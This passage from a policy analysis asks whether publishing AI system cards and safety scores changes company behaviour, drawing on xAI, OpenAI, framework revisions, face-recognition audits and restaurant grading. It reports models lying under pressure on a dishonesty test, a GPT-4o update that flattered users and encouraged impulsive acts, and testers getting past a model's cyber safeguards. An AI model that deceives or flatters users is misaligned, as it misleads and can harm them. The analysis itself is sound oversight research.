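There is better evidence that companies adopt tests that their rivals publish. xAI measured Grok 4's persuasiveness with MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word, and cited OpenAI's system card for an earlier model as the source. Grok 4 won 12% of its games. Adopting the test doesn't show that Grok became any safer. No company is known to have borrowed OpenAI's under-18 tests in the same way. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reuses the company's own refusal test instead.

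xAI also published a limit for releasing a model, which was that it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, so it passed. Soon afterwards xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that broke the company's new safety policy, according to company documents cited by Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. Publication let outsiders see the breach but did not prevent it.

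A year later the company, by then also called SpaceXAI, was late again. Forkast reports that Grok 4.5 came out with no card, and that users of the coding tool Cursor had access from 8 July 2026. California's SB 53, already in force, required a report by the time of release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken the law. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, so the delay was about six days, compared with about six weeks for Grok 4. The law may have led the company to publish sooner, but two releases are too few to tell.

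The new card also includes scores that SB 53 does not require. Grok 4.5 failed to refuse or redirect the user on 0.5% of self-harm prompts and complied with none of the prompts in the child-safety set. The company may have been following its competitors, whose cards already covered self-harm, but it gives no reason in the card. The card includes no test of how Grok treats child users.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

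OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

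OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so a bad published score cannot have caused the withdrawal. Results from the existing tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It changed course after two days of watching early use and internal signals. A system card for the update would probably have looked reassuring, because a card can put pressure on a company only over what the company has measured.

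OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to explain the known limitations of smaller updates as well as major new models. It also said it would treat behavioural problems in a model as a reason to block a release, even if they were hard to measure and user trials looked good.

OpenAI kept its promise about testing. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a better score on a similar test is not very surprising. Early measurements with real users, which showed sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, are more convincing.

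The same card said that OpenAI was working on measures of emotional dependency. By the time of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had made tests of emotional reliance and mental health part of its standard safety review before release. The product failure in April and the reaction to it probably led OpenAI to add the first new test and publish scores by August. Publishing the scores may have helped keep the tests in place, because outsiders can notice if a familiar measure disappears from the next card.

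### Releasing a model with worse scores

The October 2026 update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna is the most direct test of whether a company will hold back a model that scores badly on a child-safety measure. OpenAI released the models despite publishing sharply lower scores for them, including on emotional reliance.

Having to disclose those scores was not enough to stop the update. Publication may still have had an effect, because OpenAI might have released something worse if it had expected nobody to see the results. The company also had some reason to doubt the scores.

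The release is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's promise of May 2025. Encouraging emotional reliance seems to be the kind of behaviour that the company had said could block a launch. But it had not said how large a decline would be enough, so outsiders cannot show that it broke the promise. They could have checked if OpenAI had set a limit in advance, such as "no under-18 score may fall by more than five points".

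OpenAI had released models with worse scores before. In the GPT-5 card, it reported that the main model had become significantly worse at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. Its researchers judged the failures involving sexual content low in severity, and the company promised improvements in both categories.

OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers on 30 October, but it is hard to tell whether the October card prompted them. The Youth AI Safety Institute published its "Unacceptable Risk" rating on the same day as the card, and California's governor had signed Adam's Law the month before. OpenAI may also have planned the protections long before any of this.

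GPT-5.6 is a clearer example of tests changing a product. The UK AI Security Institute, which had early access, found ways round the model's cybersecurity safeguards within hours, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before the public release. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company had first limited access to trusted partners at the US government's request. The prospect of publication may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but it isn't needed to explain the fix.

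### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project begun at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. Companies earn one point for each item they disclose, such as the sources of the training data or the results of safety tests.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
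| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Developers submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Researchers revised the items and added new companies |

The 2024 rise is fairly good evidence that companies disclose more when somebody asks and publishes the answers. In that round, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 items each. That could account for most of the 21-point rise, although the companies were not all the same as in 2023.

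After that gain, the average fell by 18 points in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall came from the new items and companies, so it doesn't mean a typical developer withdrew 18 pieces of information. Like the *AI Transparency Atlas*, the Index measures disclosure, not safety.

### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

A published promise can restrain a company only if people notice when the company changes it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examines how AI developers have revised their safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. He left out system cards, but their thresholds often come from these frameworks.

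For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some account of its changes, such as a list or a blog post. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| Change | Number | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 (70%) |
| Commitment strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) |
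| New commitment | 151 | 94 (62%) |
| All | 392 | 252 (64%; 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) |

The 64% includes changes that the developer described only vaguely, for example by saying it had made its requirements less prescriptive. The share was 30% when counting only changes that the developer's account did not mention even in general terms. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which had published no account of those revisions.

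Google DeepMind had set one threshold at the point where AI makes research progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, and gave a doubling of the rate as an example. The next version removed the example and the dates, although the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a firm commitment to continue supporting outside research and government access, and did not mention this in its 12-item list of changes.

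Across all 12 pairs, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, the share falls to slightly under half. Publication did not stop developers from weakening their commitments, but without a comparison with unpublished policies, we cannot tell whether they would have weakened them more had they not published them.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has not obviously helped either. The share of changes not clearly announced was 60% in the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. With so few pairs, this difference is not evidence that the law made things worse. Zhu notes that the law requires a developer to justify a material revision but not to list each change. He proposes requiring a list. A document with every change marked would meet that requirement,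 and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who reviewed the coding. The models often disagreed about whether an announcement was clear or vague. Two other models coded a sample of 50 items and found somewhat lower rates but the same overall pattern. An unannounced change may be an oversight, so the study does not show that companies hid changes deliberately.

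### The audit that named face-recognition companies

The best evidence that publishing results can change an AI product comes from face recognition. In the Gender Shades audit of 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ identified people's gender from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. They named the companies and published the error rates. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

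| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not faced the same publicity, did worse in the follow-up than any of the named companies.

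The comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs the first time. They may have improved just as much from a worse starting point, or they may always have been less accurate. The named companies may also have already been working on new versions, or may have improved mainly on photographs like those in the test. Even so, publicity plausibly explains much of the change, because the largest gains came in the group to which the audit had drawn attention.

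Rodriguez and colleagues cite research on face recognition as evidence that greater transparency reduces racial bias. In that case, outsiders tested competing products and identified the worst results, so their audit is a better precedent for the Youth AI Safety Institute's ratings than for a company's own system card.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are perhaps the best-known example of disclosure changing how companies behave. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades, based on their inspection scores, to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers paid more attention to hygiene. It also estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

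A later study with more data, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019), casts serious doubt on the finding that the grades cut illness by 20%. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness there would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method also showed the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

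Inspection scores may have risen because restaurants became cleaner, but inspectors may also have become more generous once a lost point could put a B in the window. A chatbot company that marks its own tests has even more freedom to be generous. A better score in a system card should therefore come with evidence of less harm, such as fewer real conversations in which the chatbot fails to recognize that a user is in crisis.

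### What system cards lack

| Condition | Face-recognition audit | Restaurant grades | System cards for consumer chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Outside researchers | County inspectors | Mostly the company |
| Common measure | The same photographs for every company | The same scoring system for every restaurant | Each company mostly chooses its own tests |
| Repeat tests | The same photographs again | Regular inspections | Common, but the tests and rules often change |
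| Visibility | Press reports naming the companies | A letter in the window | A long document online |

Without a common measure, even one company's results can be hard to compare. Grok 4's dishonesty rate was 43% on MASK, and Grok 4.5's was 0.67% on a version called MASK-Rectified. For that version, xAI used a new set of questions derived from the old one and changed the marking so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. Grok 4.5 may be much more honest than Grok 4, but readers can't tell how much more from these two figures.

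OpenAI's under-18 evaluations come closer to meeting these conditions, because they use the same six categories for successive models. They would be much more useful if an outsider ran them on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. If OpenAI tests the next version of its abuse-image classifier on the same images and the gap in detection between racial groups has closed, that would be reasonable evidence that the product had improved, though not that publication was the cause.

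An outside tester could measure whether publishing results improves products more than reporting them privately. It could test ten chatbots with the same conversations, send each company its own results, then publish the results for five chosen at random. Six months later it could retest all ten with new conversations of the same kind. If the five named products improved more, publicity would be the likely reason. The first round would also provide a baseline, which the face-recognition study lacked for Amazon and Kairos. With only ten products, the experiment could detect only a large effect. If the tester found a danger that parents needed to know about immediately, it would have to publish that finding even if doing so spoiled the comparison.
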